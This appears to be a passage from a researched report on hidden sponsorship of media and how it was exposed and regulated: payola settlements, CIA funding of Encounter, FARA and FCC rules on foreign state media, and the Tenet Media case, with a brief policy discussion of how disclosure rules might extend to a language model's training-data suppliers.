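Under the settlement, Sony BMG had to hire a compliance officer and begin internal audits, according to United Press International's *Sony BMG settles New York payola case* (2005). The other three large record companies settled within a year. Spitzer also pursued broadcasters, and CBS Radio paid $2 million, which the New York Attorney General directed to music education. In April 2007, the FCC reached consent decrees, or negotiated settlements, with CBS Radio, Citadel, Clear Channel and Entercom, which paid $12.5 million in total. The FCC was the federal agency responsible for the rule, but it acted after a state prosecutor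 had found the evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later recommended that the FCC add modern examples to its guidance, set time limits for its cases and tell the targets of its investigations the outcome.

Some economists think the enforcement was a mistake. Reidel (2010), in *The FCC's Anti-Payola Enforcement*, builds on work by Ronald Coase to argue that payola benefits audiences and songwriters, and points out that advertisers can buy more airtime than the most popular singers get. The FCC answers, in an advisory quoted in Advertising Law Updates' *New FCC Enforcement Advisory Targets Paid Programming*, that the public mistakes an undisclosed paid message for the station's own editorial content. Reidel's argument is strongest for music, which listeners can judge by hearing it. It is weaker for an account of a war or a trade dispute,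 because most listeners cannot check it and so rely on the source.

### When the sponsor is the government at home

In January 2005 *USA Today* reported that the US Department of Education had arranged to pay Armstrong Williams, a conservative commentator, $240,000 to promote the No Child Left Behind education law. The money passed through Ketchum, a public relations firm. This arrangement, too, came to light through a document, the contract, which the newspaper obtained with a freedom-of-information request. In October 2007 the FCC proposed fines against two broadcasting companies that had aired Williams's promotion without announcing its sponsor.

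Federal agencies also produced video news releases, which are finished reports that a station can air in its news programme. In one about new Medicare drug benefits, a woman signed off as a reporter although she was working for a government contractor. Viewers, unlike the stations, did not know where the report came from. In 2004 the GAO decided that the release was "covert propaganda" and broke a ban on spending public money on unauthorised publicity. It reached the same conclusion about the Williams contract in 2005.

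The Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, disagreed about the video releases. It argued that the ban applied only to covert advocacy of a point of view, so an agency could hide its role in a report that merely gave information. Congress largely sided with the GAO in May 2005, when it required agencies to identify themselves within any prepackaged news story.

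The GAO asked whether viewers could tell who was speaking, while the Department of Justice asked whether the speaker was arguing for something. The Justice Department's test would be easy to evade, because a government can leave out inconvenient facts and still sound as if it is only informing people. The Kohler films would have raised the same problem. The GAO's test avoids it, as does the separate rule the FCC has since adopted for programmes sponsored by foreign governments.

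### Paid posts without a label

All of these cases were discovered, so we can learn little from them about how often people break disclosure rules undetected. The best attempt to measure that comes from social media, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires people to disclose when a brand has paid them for a post.

Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, collected every Twitter post from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 brands. Of more than 101 million posts, 773,393 carried a label such as "#ad". To find hidden advertisements among the rest, they trained a program to tell sponsored posts from ordinary ones. They used the labelled advertisements as examples of sponsored posts. As examples of ordinary posts, they used unlabelled ones that contained common casual phrases, such as "last night", and none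 of the most frequent advertising phrases.

The program flagged 24 percent of the remaining posts as sponsored. On the examples, it wrongly flagged 8.2 percent of the ordinary posts and caught only 89.2 percent of the advertisements. If *s* is the true share of hidden advertisements, the program should flag a share equal to 0.892*s* + 0.082(1 − *s*). Setting this equal to 0.24 makes *s* a little under 20 percent. That is about 19 million hidden advertisements, which means 96 percent of all sponsored posts had no label.

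The result depends heavily on the 8.2 percent error rate. If the program wrongly flagged 24 percent of ordinary posts, the same formula would give no hidden advertisements. The true error rate could well be higher, because the example posts were unusually chatty, and Ershov and colleagues acknowledge that this would inflate their estimate. They therefore retrained the program with a random selection of unlabelled posts as the ordinary ones. Some of these were probably hidden advertisements, which makes the program less likely to flag a post. The undisclosed share was still 82 percent, which they treat as a lower bound.

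None of these figures comes from payment records. A fan sharing a discount code may write much like someone the brand has paid, and the study cannot fully separate the two. Still, smaller studies and official checks that used other methods mostly found that at least half of paid posts lacked proper disclosure. The conclusion that people often ignore the rule is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 96 percent.

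Stricter rules made little difference. The average brand's undisclosed share fell from 98.4 percent in 2014 to 94.4 percent in 2021. After the FTC said in December 2019 that the label must come at the start of a post, only nine of the 268 brands clearly moved it. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had fined only one brand and no influencers. Readers could not reliably spot unlabelled advertisements either. When Ershov and colleagues removed the labels from known advertisements, 34 percent of the Twitter users they surveyed failed to recognise them as sponsored.

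### Which links a model's supply chain has

Payola left evidence because a promoter had to deal with a specific person at a station and then explain the expense to an employer. Broadcasts were also public and the same for every listener, so a monitoring company could keep a record of them. Songwriters who lost airtime had a reason to complain, and investigators with subpoenas were eventually willing to hear their complaints.

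Workers who write or rate example answers for fine-tuning a language model are in a similar position to a disc jockey, because they have an employer and a government could secretly pay them to favour its account of events. A rule like section 507 could require both the payer and the worker to disclose the payment to the model provider, and a duty of reasonable diligence could require the provider to ask about such payments. The same rules would work for a company that licenses a news archive to the provider. A chain of declarations would be easiest to build where contracts already exist with the people or companies supplying the material.

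Section 317 requires a station to use reasonable diligence only with people it deals with directly. A firm like Piro, which publishes on the open web, has no contract with the provider that collects its pages, so a literal copy of section 317 would not require the provider to ask who paid for the pages.

The Kohler rulings suggest a stricter standard. The FCC expected stations to notice clues in the films even if NAM had never contacted them. A sponsor's notice on a web page and an entry in the FARA register are both clues of that kind. A provider could search for them by computer, though it would miss any sponsor who had neither registered nor labelled the page.

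Free state newspapers are harder to bring within the rule. A law modelled on section 317 could require disclosure if a state news agency offered a provider its archive free to get its text into a model, because the offer would resemble NAM's free films. But a government that puts newspapers online for its own citizens has not offered the provider anything. A state that owns the developer does not need to offer anything either, and it would benefit from the same gap that Dick Clark did.

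Monitoring what a model tells people is also much harder, because outsiders have no record of its answers comparable to the log that the House subcommittee subpoenaed. They can question the model themselves and look for a pattern, but they could not identify a payment from a pattern alone. In Clark's case, experts disagreed even though they knew what was played and who owned it.

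## 1950–1977: Secret state funding of magazines, radio and journalists, and how it was exposed

In the early decades of the Cold War, the American government, through the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), paid for magazines, books and radio stations and hid this from their audiences. Every president from Harry Truman to Lyndon Johnson approved such programmes, according to the National Archives' *ISCAP Appeal Release on CIA History 1999* (2024). Much of the inside detail comes from a secret history that CIA historian Michael Warner wrote in 1999 and the government has since partly declassified.

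The disclosure laws did not cover this funding. FARA did not apply because the CIA was not a foreign principal. Section 317 did not apply to the agency's best-known magazine, which was published in London, or to its radio stations, which broadcast to Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union.

### How the CIA paid for a magazine

The Congress for Cultural Freedom grew out of a meeting of writers and scholars in West Berlin in June 1950. Michael Josselson, who secretly worked for the CIA, ran its office in Paris. According to the CIA history, the operation's main aim was to rally left-wing intellectuals to defend a free society and expose totalitarian abuses. By 1960 the Congress had committees in 19 countries and six major journals.

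The most admired of these journals was *Encounter*, a monthly of literature and politics that first appeared in October 1953. Its editors were the English poet Stephen Spender and the American writer Irving Kristol. Harding's study *‘Our greatest asset’* takes its title from Josselson's description of the magazine.

The British Foreign Office also secretly funded *Encounter*, alongside the CIA, according to the investigative news site Declassified UK. Monty Woodhouse, an officer of the British intelligence service MI6, had the job of planning how the magazine would operate. He also worked with the Information Research Department, Britain's secret Cold War propaganda unit. A British version of FARA would have exposed only the CIA's role, because the other sponsor was Britain's own government.

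The CIA needed a believable source for this money. At first its officers sometimes handed over cash and said it came from an anonymous donor. The CIA's *Trial and Error*, a chapter of Warner's history, explains that the sums soon became too large for that story, so the agency set up dummy foundations and also passed money through real ones. An internal study in 1966 concluded that real foundations gave the best cover, especially for organisations that had to assure their members that their income was private and respectable.

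The scale became clear only later, when the Church Committee, a U.S. Senate committee led by Frank Church, investigated the intelligence agencies. It found CIA money in at least 108 of the 700 grants over $10,000 that 164 foundations made between 1963 and 1966, and in nearly half of those for international activities. These figures exclude the three largest foundations, Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie.

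Reporters later traced one payment most of the way to *Encounter*. The CIA supplied small funds that existed mainly on paper, and some of these gave money to the Independence Foundation in Boston. That foundation gave $15,000 to the Sidney and Esther Rabb Charitable Foundation, which soon gave the same amount to the Farfield Foundation, the public patron of the Congress for Cultural Freedom. The Congress published *Encounter*, which by Kristol's account lost about $40,000 a year.

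The payment would have covered more than a third of a year's loss, but nobody can show that these dollars reached the magazine. Burke (1967), in *How Patman Expose Died*, found that the conduits had mixed their money too thoroughly for anyone to identify it with certainty. The Congress also gave up *Encounter* in 1964, possibly before this payment.

Kristol saw only the last conduit, the Farfield Foundation, and it looked genuine. Its head, Julius Fleischmann, had a yacht, his fellow trustees were plainly rich, and it also supported a Shakespeare festival. Three members of the Congress's American branch wrote to Fleischmann about rumours of government money, and he told them nothing. A duty like the one in section 317, to question only the people one deals with directly, would probably have produced the same result. Today's conduits may be advertising agencies, as with the Hanover Institute.

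### The tax files

In late 1957 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, gave tax-exempt foundations a new form, the 990-A. One part listed the donations a foundation had received, and only the IRS was supposed to see it. The other part listed the grants the foundation had made, and anyone could ask to read it. The instructions were confusing, so accountants often attached both lists to the public part, and clerks filed them without noticing. Public files in IRS offices therefore began to show who was giving money to the CIA's conduits and where the conduits sent it.

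Representative Wright Patman of Texas was the first to expose part of the network. In 1964, while investigating tax-exempt foundations for a House committee, he became interested in the J. M. Kaplan Fund, a real foundation built on a grape juice fortune. An IRS official told him privately about the fund's connection with the CIA. Patman asked the CIA for details, and an officer visited him, answered all but one of his questions and promised more information, which Patman never received.

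On 31 August Patman announced at a public hearing that the CIA had used the Kaplan Fund as a conduit, and he named eight smaller funds that had contributed to it. A newspaper report kept in the CIA's files lists $185,000 from the Price Fund and $140,000 from the Borden Trust among the contributions, and quotes his complaint that "this committee has been trifled with". Officials persuaded him to say no more in public, and the story faded. The head of one CIA evaluation group concluded that the agency should keep using foundations but do so "more professionally and extensively".

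The CIA stopped using the eight funds, and the IRS restricted access to their files, but the foundations that had received the funds' money had misfiled their own forms. In October 1966 an internal CIA study warned that the public record was far more damaging, and far easier to consult, than anyone had assumed. The agency's grants stood out because they were unusually large and clustered in the small field of international activities. An investigator who identified one grant could use it to find the others.

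### Reporters and an insider

The *New York Times* assigned several reporters to the subject in late 1965. They worked from Patman's disclosures and from rumours about the CIA's presence in American institutions. In April 1966 the newspaper published five articles, one of which reported that *Encounter* had previously received CIA money indirectly.

Spender, Kristol and Melvin Lasky, who had replaced Kristol as the American editor, wrote to the *Times* that they knew of no such support. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. and three others wrote to defend the Congress's independence. The *Times* did not withdraw its statement, but it said it had not meant to question anyone's independence. The Irish writer Conor Cruise O'Brien, in *Some Encounters with the Culturally Free*, reports that Schlesinger later admitted he had known of the subsidy while he was in government, and that the press quoted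 Lasky as admitting he had known since 1963.

*Ramparts*, a left-wing monthly, had a source inside the National Student Association, which represented American students at international meetings. Michael Wood, a fundraiser for the association, had learned through his work that the CIA had paid for the association's foreign activities since the early 1950s. Usually only the association's president and vice president for international affairs knew. The CIA briefed them each year after their election and asked them to sign a secrecy agreement.

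Wood's account was only his word against the association's, so *Ramparts* set out to check it. According to The Harvard Crimson, the magazine hired researchers around the country, and three at Harvard found that the Independence Foundation was giving the association up to $80,000 a year. Others noticed foundations receiving and giving matching sums. In 1964, for example, the Rabb foundation received $6,000 from the Price Fund, one of the eight that Patman had named, and gave the student association $6,000 to pay off a debt.

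The State Department confirmed the National Student Association's CIA funding on 14 February 1967, and *Ramparts* published the full story in *National Student Association and The CIA* (1967). Reporters followed the same tax records and, in less than a week, exposed CIA funding of dozens of academic, labour and cultural organisations. In May, Thomas Braden, who had run the CIA division responsible, wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that he was proud of the work and that a CIA agent had become an editor of *Encounter*. Josselson denied the claim about *Encounter* in an interview, according to The Common Reader's *Stephen Spender and the CIA*.

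### The 1967 rule and its gaps

President Johnson appointed a three-man committee the day after the State Department's confirmation. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, chaired it and served with John Gardner, the secretary of health, education and welfare, and Richard Helms, the director of the CIA. In his *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Katzenbach) to President Johnson*, Katzenbach reported that Helms wanted more leeway than the draft policy allowed and that Gardner wanted almost none. Katzenbach later testified that Johnson also wanted the committee to head off a full congressional investigation.

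The committee recommended that no federal agency give covert financial support, directly or indirectly, to American educational or private voluntary organisations. Johnson accepted the policy on 29 March, in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Report*, and directed all agencies to follow it. But he did not issue it as an executive order, and Congress did not make it law.

The CIA read the rule narrowly. In May, Desmond FitzGerald, who ran its covert operations, told his officers that they could still have secret relationships with American companies and fund international organisations based abroad. The rule also did not mention individuals, so the agency went on using American academics. The CIA had until the end of 1967 to stop paying the organisations the rule covered, and before then it gave some of them large advances, in some cases enough for two more years. The Church Committee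 later found that the CIA had obeyed the rule, but judged that many of the new restrictions were meant mainly to prevent further exposure.

Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty were among those that received advances. Two front organisations, the Free Europe Committee and the American Committee for Liberation, had hidden the CIA's role in the stations. Jessup, the secretary of the White House committee that reviewed covert operations, recorded that its members spent more time on whether to continue the stations than on anything else. The CIA supported the stations until 1971. The government then moved them to an official broadcasting board, funded openly through the State Department.

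Katzenbach's committee had also proposed open public funding for other organisations, but nothing came of this until Congress created the National Endowment for Democracy in 1983. At least some outlets could survive without secrecy, as the radio stations did. Their position was unusually favourable, though, because few listeners behind the Iron Curtain can have thought the programmes were neutral. A student association or a literary magazine depended much more on seeming independent. After the exposures of 1967, Senator Richard Russell told reporters that further aid to such groups had become so suspect that it was almost worthless, according to Time's *Pandora's Cashbox*.

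### Journalists, books and "fallout"

The Church Committee had evidence that no reporter could get, including sworn testimony and the CIA's own files. It could read most documents on operations before 1967, but on the media it saw only summaries and about 20 selected cases, from which the agency had removed the names.

In 1976 the committee reported that the CIA had secret relationships with about 50 American journalists or employees of American news organisations, and paid about half of them. They belonged to a worldwide network of several hundred people, most of them foreigners, who supplied intelligence and sometimes placed propaganda. In 1977 the reporter Carl Bernstein, drawing on interviews with CIA officials and others, put the American figure at 75 to 90 in Rolling Stone. Both figures are uncertain, because the committee relied on what the agency chose to show it and Bernstein on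 what his sources chose to tell him.

The committee also found that the CIA had produced, subsidised or sponsored well over a thousand books by the end of 1967, about a quarter of them in English. Often the author did not know of the CIA's involvement. One CIA writer reviewed one of the agency's books in the *New York Times*. After the student scandal, FitzGerald ordered his officers to stop publishing in the United States, but he accepted that material from abroad would still reach Americans, writing that this "fallout", as the agency called it, was "inevitable and consequently permissible".

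More than 30 American newspapers subscribed to one of two news services that the CIA controlled in Europe. The agency told a senior person at the major newspapers who controlled the services, but their readers were not told. During Chile's 1970 election, the CIA noted that material on its chosen themes had appeared in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. The agency had a procedure for warning senior American officials, but not the public, if propaganda that it had disguised as an enemy's might mislead them.

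The fallout from covert propaganda was worst where reporters had few other sources, as with China in the 1960s. Chatbots have the same weakness when only state outlets have covered a place, as with the village of Volnoye.

The CIA limited its use of journalists in two steps. In 1973 its director, William Colby, decided that, as a general policy, the agency would no longer secretly use staff at major American news organisations. In February 1976 his successor, George Bush, ended all paid or contractual relationships with correspondents accredited to American news organisations. The 1976 rule did not cover freelance writers, employees without press credentials, or anyone who helped without pay. The agency told the committee that it would end fewer than half of its roughly 50 relationships.

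The *New York Times* returned to the subject in December 1977 with a series based on interviews with insiders. One article, reprinted in The Transnational's *Worldwide Propaganda Network Built by the C.I.A* (2023), described how the two front organisations had shielded the radio stations. It also quoted a man who said that Moscow directly financed almost every left-wing newspaper in Europe. He claimed that "we knew when the courier was coming" and how much money he carried. The Soviet Union did spend heavily on propaganda abroad, but a sweeping remark from someone on the other side is weak evidence about any one newspaper. Investigators had stronger evidence for the American cases, in the form of tax forms and CIA files.

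### Did the money change what *Encounter* printed?

The journalist Frances Stonor Saunders made the best-known case against *Encounter* in *Who Paid the Piper?* (1999). She called it "resolutely ideological" and treated its contents as part of an anti-communist campaign. Other historians think this gives the CIA too much credit. Hugh Wilford, for instance, describes the editors as active participants with purposes of their own.

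Harding searched the surviving papers for signs of interference and found only two articles that Josselson had stopped, one of which appeared in another of the Congress's magazines. Josselson once complained that *Encounter* was the weakest link in the chain, which suggests that he did not control it. Harding also asks what Cold War purpose Philip Larkin's poems or Nancy Mitford's essay on upper-class English could have served.

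O'Brien had reached a different conclusion in 1963, before he knew about the CIA's involvement. Reviewing an anthology of the magazine's first ten years, he noticed that its political writers were vigilant about oppression in communist countries but almost silent about it in countries allied with the United States, such as Guatemala, South Korea and Cuba under the dictator Fulgencio Batista. They also played down the oppression of Black Americans until the news made that impossible. When the funding was exposed, he argued that nobody would have needed to pressure an editor whom the CIA had chosen.

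These findings are compatible. A sponsor who chooses sympathetic editors has little reason to stop articles later, so finding no censorship in the archives does not show that the money had no influence. The CIA also exerted influence by choosing whom to keep funding. In the mid-1950s it cut off the Congress's American branch, whose quarrels over Senator Joseph McCarthy had made it too controversial.

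An article could be useful without praising American policy. Josselson insisted that the Congress criticise the United States, because the non-communist left would not otherwise trust it. In 1953 the Congress asked President Eisenhower to spare Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom a court had sentenced to death for passing atomic secrets to Moscow. Frank Wisner, a senior CIA official, also wanted the operation to persuade Europeans that America was not "a cultural desert". Harding shows that *Encounter* published far more American literature than its London rival, and regards this as one of its achievements. This was also what Wisner had hoped for, even if the editors chose the work simply because they liked it.

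Harding is convinced that Spender did not know about the secret funding, mainly because of a pained and angry letter Spender wrote in April 1967 to someone who had suggested he should have known. Spender resigned soon afterwards. Walter Laqueur, who co-edited another of the Congress's journals, told the CIA's historians that he had not known, "nor did I try very hard to find out". Norman Podhoretz, who was once a candidate to edit *Encounter*, had heard the rumours and later doubted that knowing the truth would have made him refuse the job.

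Josselson argued that writers who did not know where the money came from could not be influenced by it. That may be true of a poet who sent in a poem, but some of the people who decided which magazines would exist and who would edit them did know. Laqueur offered a better defence, that private foundations would probably have allowed the Congress less freedom than the CIA did. If he was right, *Encounter*'s independence was real, but its readers were still not told who funded it, which many of them would have wanted to know. T. S. Eliot refused to write for the magazine in 1953 because he thought it was obviously "published under American auspices".

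### Slant and sponsorship

O'Brien found a slant by reading the magazine, but he could not have discovered the CIA's funding that way, because a privately funded magazine with anti-communist editors might well have left out the same things. The people who followed the tax records could show that money had passed between foundations without learning whether it had changed any article.

Sponsored work can also have no political slant. In 1967 the CIA published or subsidised at least 200 books, including some on wildlife and safaris and a Swahili translation of Machiavelli's *The Prince*. No careful reader of these books would have suspected that an intelligence agency was involved. Similarly, a language model could pass every test for political slant and still have a state sponsor. To find that sponsor, an investigator would need the equivalent of the tax files, such as contracts and records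 of payments and training data sources.

When the CIA learned that *Ramparts* was about to expose it, the agency treated the magazine's slant as a sign of sponsorship. It investigated the staff, looked for foreign money behind the story and sent the White House a report on the managing editor, Robert Scheer. The Church Committee described this search but did not report that the agency found any foreign sponsor.

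## 2017–2026: Disclosure rules applied to foreign state media online and on air

The Department of Justice revived enforcement of FARA in 2017, starting with RT, a television channel publicly known to be funded by the Russian government. In January of that year, American intelligence agencies described RT as part of Russia's effort to influence the 2016 election. The department told T&R Productions, which ran the Washington studios of RT's American service, to register, and the company did so that November. CGTN America, the Washington arm of China's state television, registered in February 2019.

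Both continued to broadcast. RT soon lost its press credentials for Congress, but RT America stayed open until March 2022, when American distributors dropped the channel after Russia invaded Ukraine. Registration put contracts and payments on the public record, although RT's ownership was already public.

In 2019, a federal court ordered RM Broadcasting, a Florida company, to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). RM bought time on a radio station near Washington and sold it to Rossiya Segodnya, a Russian state news agency, for its Sputnik programmes. RM argued that it was only reselling airtime, but the court ruled that the contract gave Rossiya Segodnya enough direction or control to make RM its agent. RM could not make commitments that bound Rossiya Segodnya, as an agent in ordinary law can, but the court held that FARA does not require this. The Justice Department's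 *Amending and Clarifying Foreign Agents Registration Act Regulations* (2025), a set of proposed changes to the FARA rules, cites the ruling on that point.

The department has also applied the law to programmes that avoid politics. *FARA Enforcement in 2025*, a review by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes an October 2024 opinion on the American subsidiary of a foreign state media company. The subsidiary planned cultural and educational programmes for emigrants from the parent company's home country. The department told it to register, largely because the parent company served the state's "strategic goals", such as persuading emigrants to return and invest.

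### Tenet Media

In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged two RT employees, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, with conspiring to violate FARA and to launder money. Both were at large, so the details come from the indictment, not a trial.

According to the indictment, RT secretly sent almost $10 million to a company in Tennessee, which reporters identified as Tenet Media. The money went through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, with some transfers labeled as payments for iPhones and other electronics. The transfers from RT made up about 90 percent of Tenet's bank deposits between October 2023 and August 2024. Tenet passed about $8.7 million to the production companies of three American commentators.

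Prosecutors said Tenet's founders knew where the money came from and called their backers "the Russians" in private messages. The founders told commentators that the sponsor was a rich European banker named Eduard Grigoriann, whom RT had invented. When one commentator asked about Grigoriann, he received a one-page profile with a picture of a man in a private jet. Prosecutors charged none of the commentators. Tim Pool, Dave Rubin and Benny Johnson, who had made programmes for Tenet, said they were victims and had kept control of their content.

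Grigoriann served the same purpose as Julius Fleischmann of the Farfield Foundation, a real person who gave *Encounter*'s contributors a believable patron, although Grigoriann did not exist. In both cases, the people whose names drew the audience could deny knowing that a state was funding them.

The indictment describes one direct attempt to shape coverage. After gunmen attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, Afanasyeva, using a false name, asked Tenet to blame Ukraine and the United States, although Islamic State had claimed responsibility. One of the founders replied that a commentator was happy to cover it. But many of the company's nearly 2,000 videos were about American subjects such as immigration and inflation. A viewer looking for praise of Russia would have found nothing suspicious in those videos, and investigators needed bank records and private messages to make the case.

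### Who must ask whom before a broadcast

The FCC addressed hidden foreign sponsorship through the stations that sold the airtime. Reuters had reported in 2015 that China Radio International, a state broadcaster, was behind at least 33 stations in 14 countries, through companies that obscured its role. Section 317 already required American stations to name whoever paid for a programme, but a station could comply by naming the company that leased the airtime, which listeners would not necessarily connect with a government.

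In April 2021 the FCC adopted a disclosure rule for programmes aired on leased airtime. It covers programmes from foreign governments and political parties, their agents registered under FARA, and American-based outlets that have reported to the FCC that a foreign government owns or controls them. The commission said in the order that the public's interest in knowing a sponsor is even more important when the sponsor is a foreign government, as quoted in the FCC's *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026).

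Suppose a firm called Harbour Media wants to lease two hours a night on a station in Virginia. Under the 2021 rule, the station had to do the following when it signed the lease and again at each renewal:

1. Tell Harbour Media about the disclosure rule.
2. Ask whether Harbour Media was itself a foreign government, party, agent or state outlet of the kind the rule covers.
3. Ask whether it knew of any such body further back in the chain that had made or supplied the programmes and had given something to get them on air.
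4. Search the FARA register and the FCC's list of foreign outlets for Harbour Media's name.
5. Keep a record of these inquiries.

If the answer was yes, the station had to announce the name of the foreign body and the country behind it at the start and end of the programme, and every hour during a long one. It also had to put the information in its online public file.

The National Association of Broadcasters and two other groups challenged the fourth step, and the federal appeals court in Washington struck it down in July 2022. The court held that the FCC could not require stations to search government databases, because section 317 limits a station's inquiries to its employees and the people it deals with directly. After the ruling, a station that asked Harbour Media the right questions could accept a false answer without checking a free public website.

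The FCC revised the rule in June 2024 to get around this. The station and the lessee must now both complete written certifications, or the lessee can instead give the station screenshots of its own searches of the two government lists. With the screenshots, the station gets the search results from someone it deals with directly, as the statute requires. The revision also extended the rule to paid advertisements about public issues, but not to advertisements for products or political candidates.

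A certification makes it harder for a lessee to claim later that the station never asked. The search is less useful because the lists contain only organisations that have already declared themselves. It would not have found RM Broadcasting before the court ordered the company to register. The rule also applies only to broadcasting, so it did not cover Tenet, which published on YouTube and other websites.

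### Who controls the station

The rule on leased airtime does not cover a state that owns part of the station. In 2025 the FCC proposed that licence holders declare whether a foreign adversary controls them, and it adopted the proposal on 29 January 2026. The foreign adversaries are those on a Commerce Department list: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The order covers most of the communications industry, including telephone companies, but one of the FCC's stated reasons for it is that an adversary could influence what broadcasters air.

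The FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2026) explains which licence holders must report control by a foreign adversary. Holders of the licences that the commission considers riskier must state whether they are under such control. A second group, which includes broadcasters with five or fewer employees, must file only if they are. Ownership by an adversary counts as control, and so does acting at an adversary's order or request or being based in an adversary country.

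If someone from an adversary country holds 10 percent or more of the company, the company must answer yes, even if it believes that the investor has no real influence. It can then try to prove the lack of influence with clear and convincing evidence. Any company that answers yes must list everyone with a stake of at least 5 percent, draw a diagram of its ownership, describe the adversary's control and certify that the information is true. A company that makes a false declaration, or fails to make one, can be fined or lose its licence. Stations must also send the FCC a copy of the information if someone leasing airtime turns out to be a foreign adversary.

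In a news release, the FCC (2026) promised the public a list of licence holders under foreign adversary control. Its order on such control took effect on 9 June 2026, as Brooks, Class and colleagues (2026) had expected in *FCC Foreign Adversary Control Order Takes Effect June 9*. But most companies have 60 days to file after the FCC announces that its filing system is open, and small ones have 120. As of 8 June the FCC had not made that announcement, so nobody could say how many companies would report adversary control.

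The FCC can demand these answers because broadcasters, unlike website publishers, need a federal licence to operate, and losing it is a more immediate threat than a trial.

### Fewer prosecutions

On 5 February 2025, her first day in office, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges in foreign agent cases only for "conduct similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". The same restriction applied to section 951, a separate law that makes it a crime to act for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. In other cases, the department would rely on civil suits, new regulations and guidance. Bondi also closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which, according to Mayer Brown, had produced many of the investigations into efforts to sway policy or public opinion.

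The *2025 Annual Review* of FARA by the law firm Saul Ewing found no significant new prosecutions that year. The memo most directly affected the case of Henry Cuellar, a Texas congressman whom prosecutors had accused of taking bribes to promote Azerbaijan's interests. Prosecutors cited it when they dropped the foreign-agent charges, and President Trump later pardoned him on the rest.

Most of the other cases went ahead, with mixed results. Pras Michel, a musician convicted over a secret lobbying campaign, was sentenced to 14 years in prison in November 2025. In December, a jury deadlocked in the trial of Linda Sun, a former aide to two New York governors. Prosecutors accused her of removing references to Taiwan and the Uyghurs from official statements on China's behalf. Her retrial is due to begin in January 2027. A jury has since convicted David Rivera, a former Florida congressman, of FARA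 violations, according to FARA.us's *Final Rules (Finally)?* (2026).

The case of Sue Terry, a former CIA analyst, relates more closely to state narratives. Prosecutors alleged that she argued for particular policies in articles and media appearances at the direction of a South Korean intelligence officer. Terry replied that the government had unfairly singled out work for a close ally, and the Justice Department answered that FARA applies to any undisclosed principal, friendly or not. The department halted the prosecution in October 2026 under an agreement with Terry, according to Law360's *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*.

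There were signs of a change in the second half of 2026. On 16 September the Justice Department publicly warned that undisclosed agents, "false affiliations" and covert funding could bring criminal charges, according to Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026). Two lawyers, Aaron and Hickey, discussed the announcement, which they considered unusual, in the podcast *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (2026). The indictments that followed still looked more like spy cases. The Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) concerns alleged surveillance connected with a Silicon Valley defence company. On 1 December a grand jury charged a Chinese citizen whom border officers had encountered at Detroit's airport, according to the department's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges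 of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026).

The department can still sue an unregistered publisher, but it has to act quickly. In *Attorney General v. Wynn* (2024), the appeals court in Washington held that the duty to register ends when the agent stops working for the principal. A firm that finishes a six-month publicity campaign before officials notice may therefore never have to file its contract, at least in that court's jurisdiction. A bipartisan Senate bill from 2025 would let the attorney general order registration even after the work has ended.

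Voluntary compliance does not seem to have collapsed. Saul Ewing counted slightly more registrations in 2025 than in 2024, and Israel was among the countries that appeared most often as new principals. But without prosecutions or other checks, the register cannot show how many agents failed to register.

### A label for web pages

The FARA regulations date from 2007, before most people got news through social media. In January 2025 the Justice Department published a proposed revision, which would make three changes that affect state media.

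First, labels would have to name the principal's country. RT's American company, for example, registered as an agent of TV-Novosti, a name that would mean little to most viewers. Both commenters on this proposal thought it unnecessary because the country was already on file. The department replied that many in the audience never look at the file.

Second, the standard label would go at the beginning of the material, in the same language as the material and in easily readable type. Materials with a byline or author profile would need a statement there too. Requirements for websites and social media would depend on whether the agent could edit the page's layout. If a post had no room for the full statement, the agent could embed it as an image. People could still read the label, but a program that collects only the page's text would not capture it.

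Third, internet video and audio would follow the same rules as broadcasts. The statement would come at the start and end, and every hour in longer programmes, because people tune in late.

The proposal would also change who must register. The exemption for private trade would no longer cover work that indirectly promotes a foreign government's interests. The exemption for activities that mainly serve domestic interests would not apply if a foreign government influenced the work or was its main beneficiary. But the department would drop its 1984 view that promoting tourism is political.

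For more than a year, the proposal seemed to have stalled. In August 2026, the department said it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all" of the changes, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). The department expected to clarify the labelling of digital media and broaden the exemptions for companies and law firms, but gave no date. The 2007 regulations, which allow a website to put its label on the home page, remain in force until the department acts.

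### The states write their own laws

Texas, Nebraska, Louisiana, Arkansas and Oklahoma passed foreign-agent registration laws in 2025, according to *State FARA Laws Pose Unique Constitutional Challenges* (Langton, 2026). Indiana followed in March 2026. *State Foreign Influence Legislation*, a tracker by ICNL, which studies nonprofit law, lists similar bills in several other states but still shows Oklahoma's as pending.

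Unlike FARA, these laws apply only to listed countries, usually some or all of the foreign adversaries on the federal list. None of the lists includes Israel, so the laws would not apply to the firms that publish websites for its government. FARA does apply to them because it covers every country.

Some state laws are very broad. In Arkansas, an organisation must register if it engages in political activity and has received anything of value, however small, from a "hostile foreign principal" in the past five years. That term includes any company based in China. Read literally, the law would cover a manufacturer that sold one machine to a Chinese customer and later lobbied the state legislature. Indiana's law excludes ordinary commercial sales.

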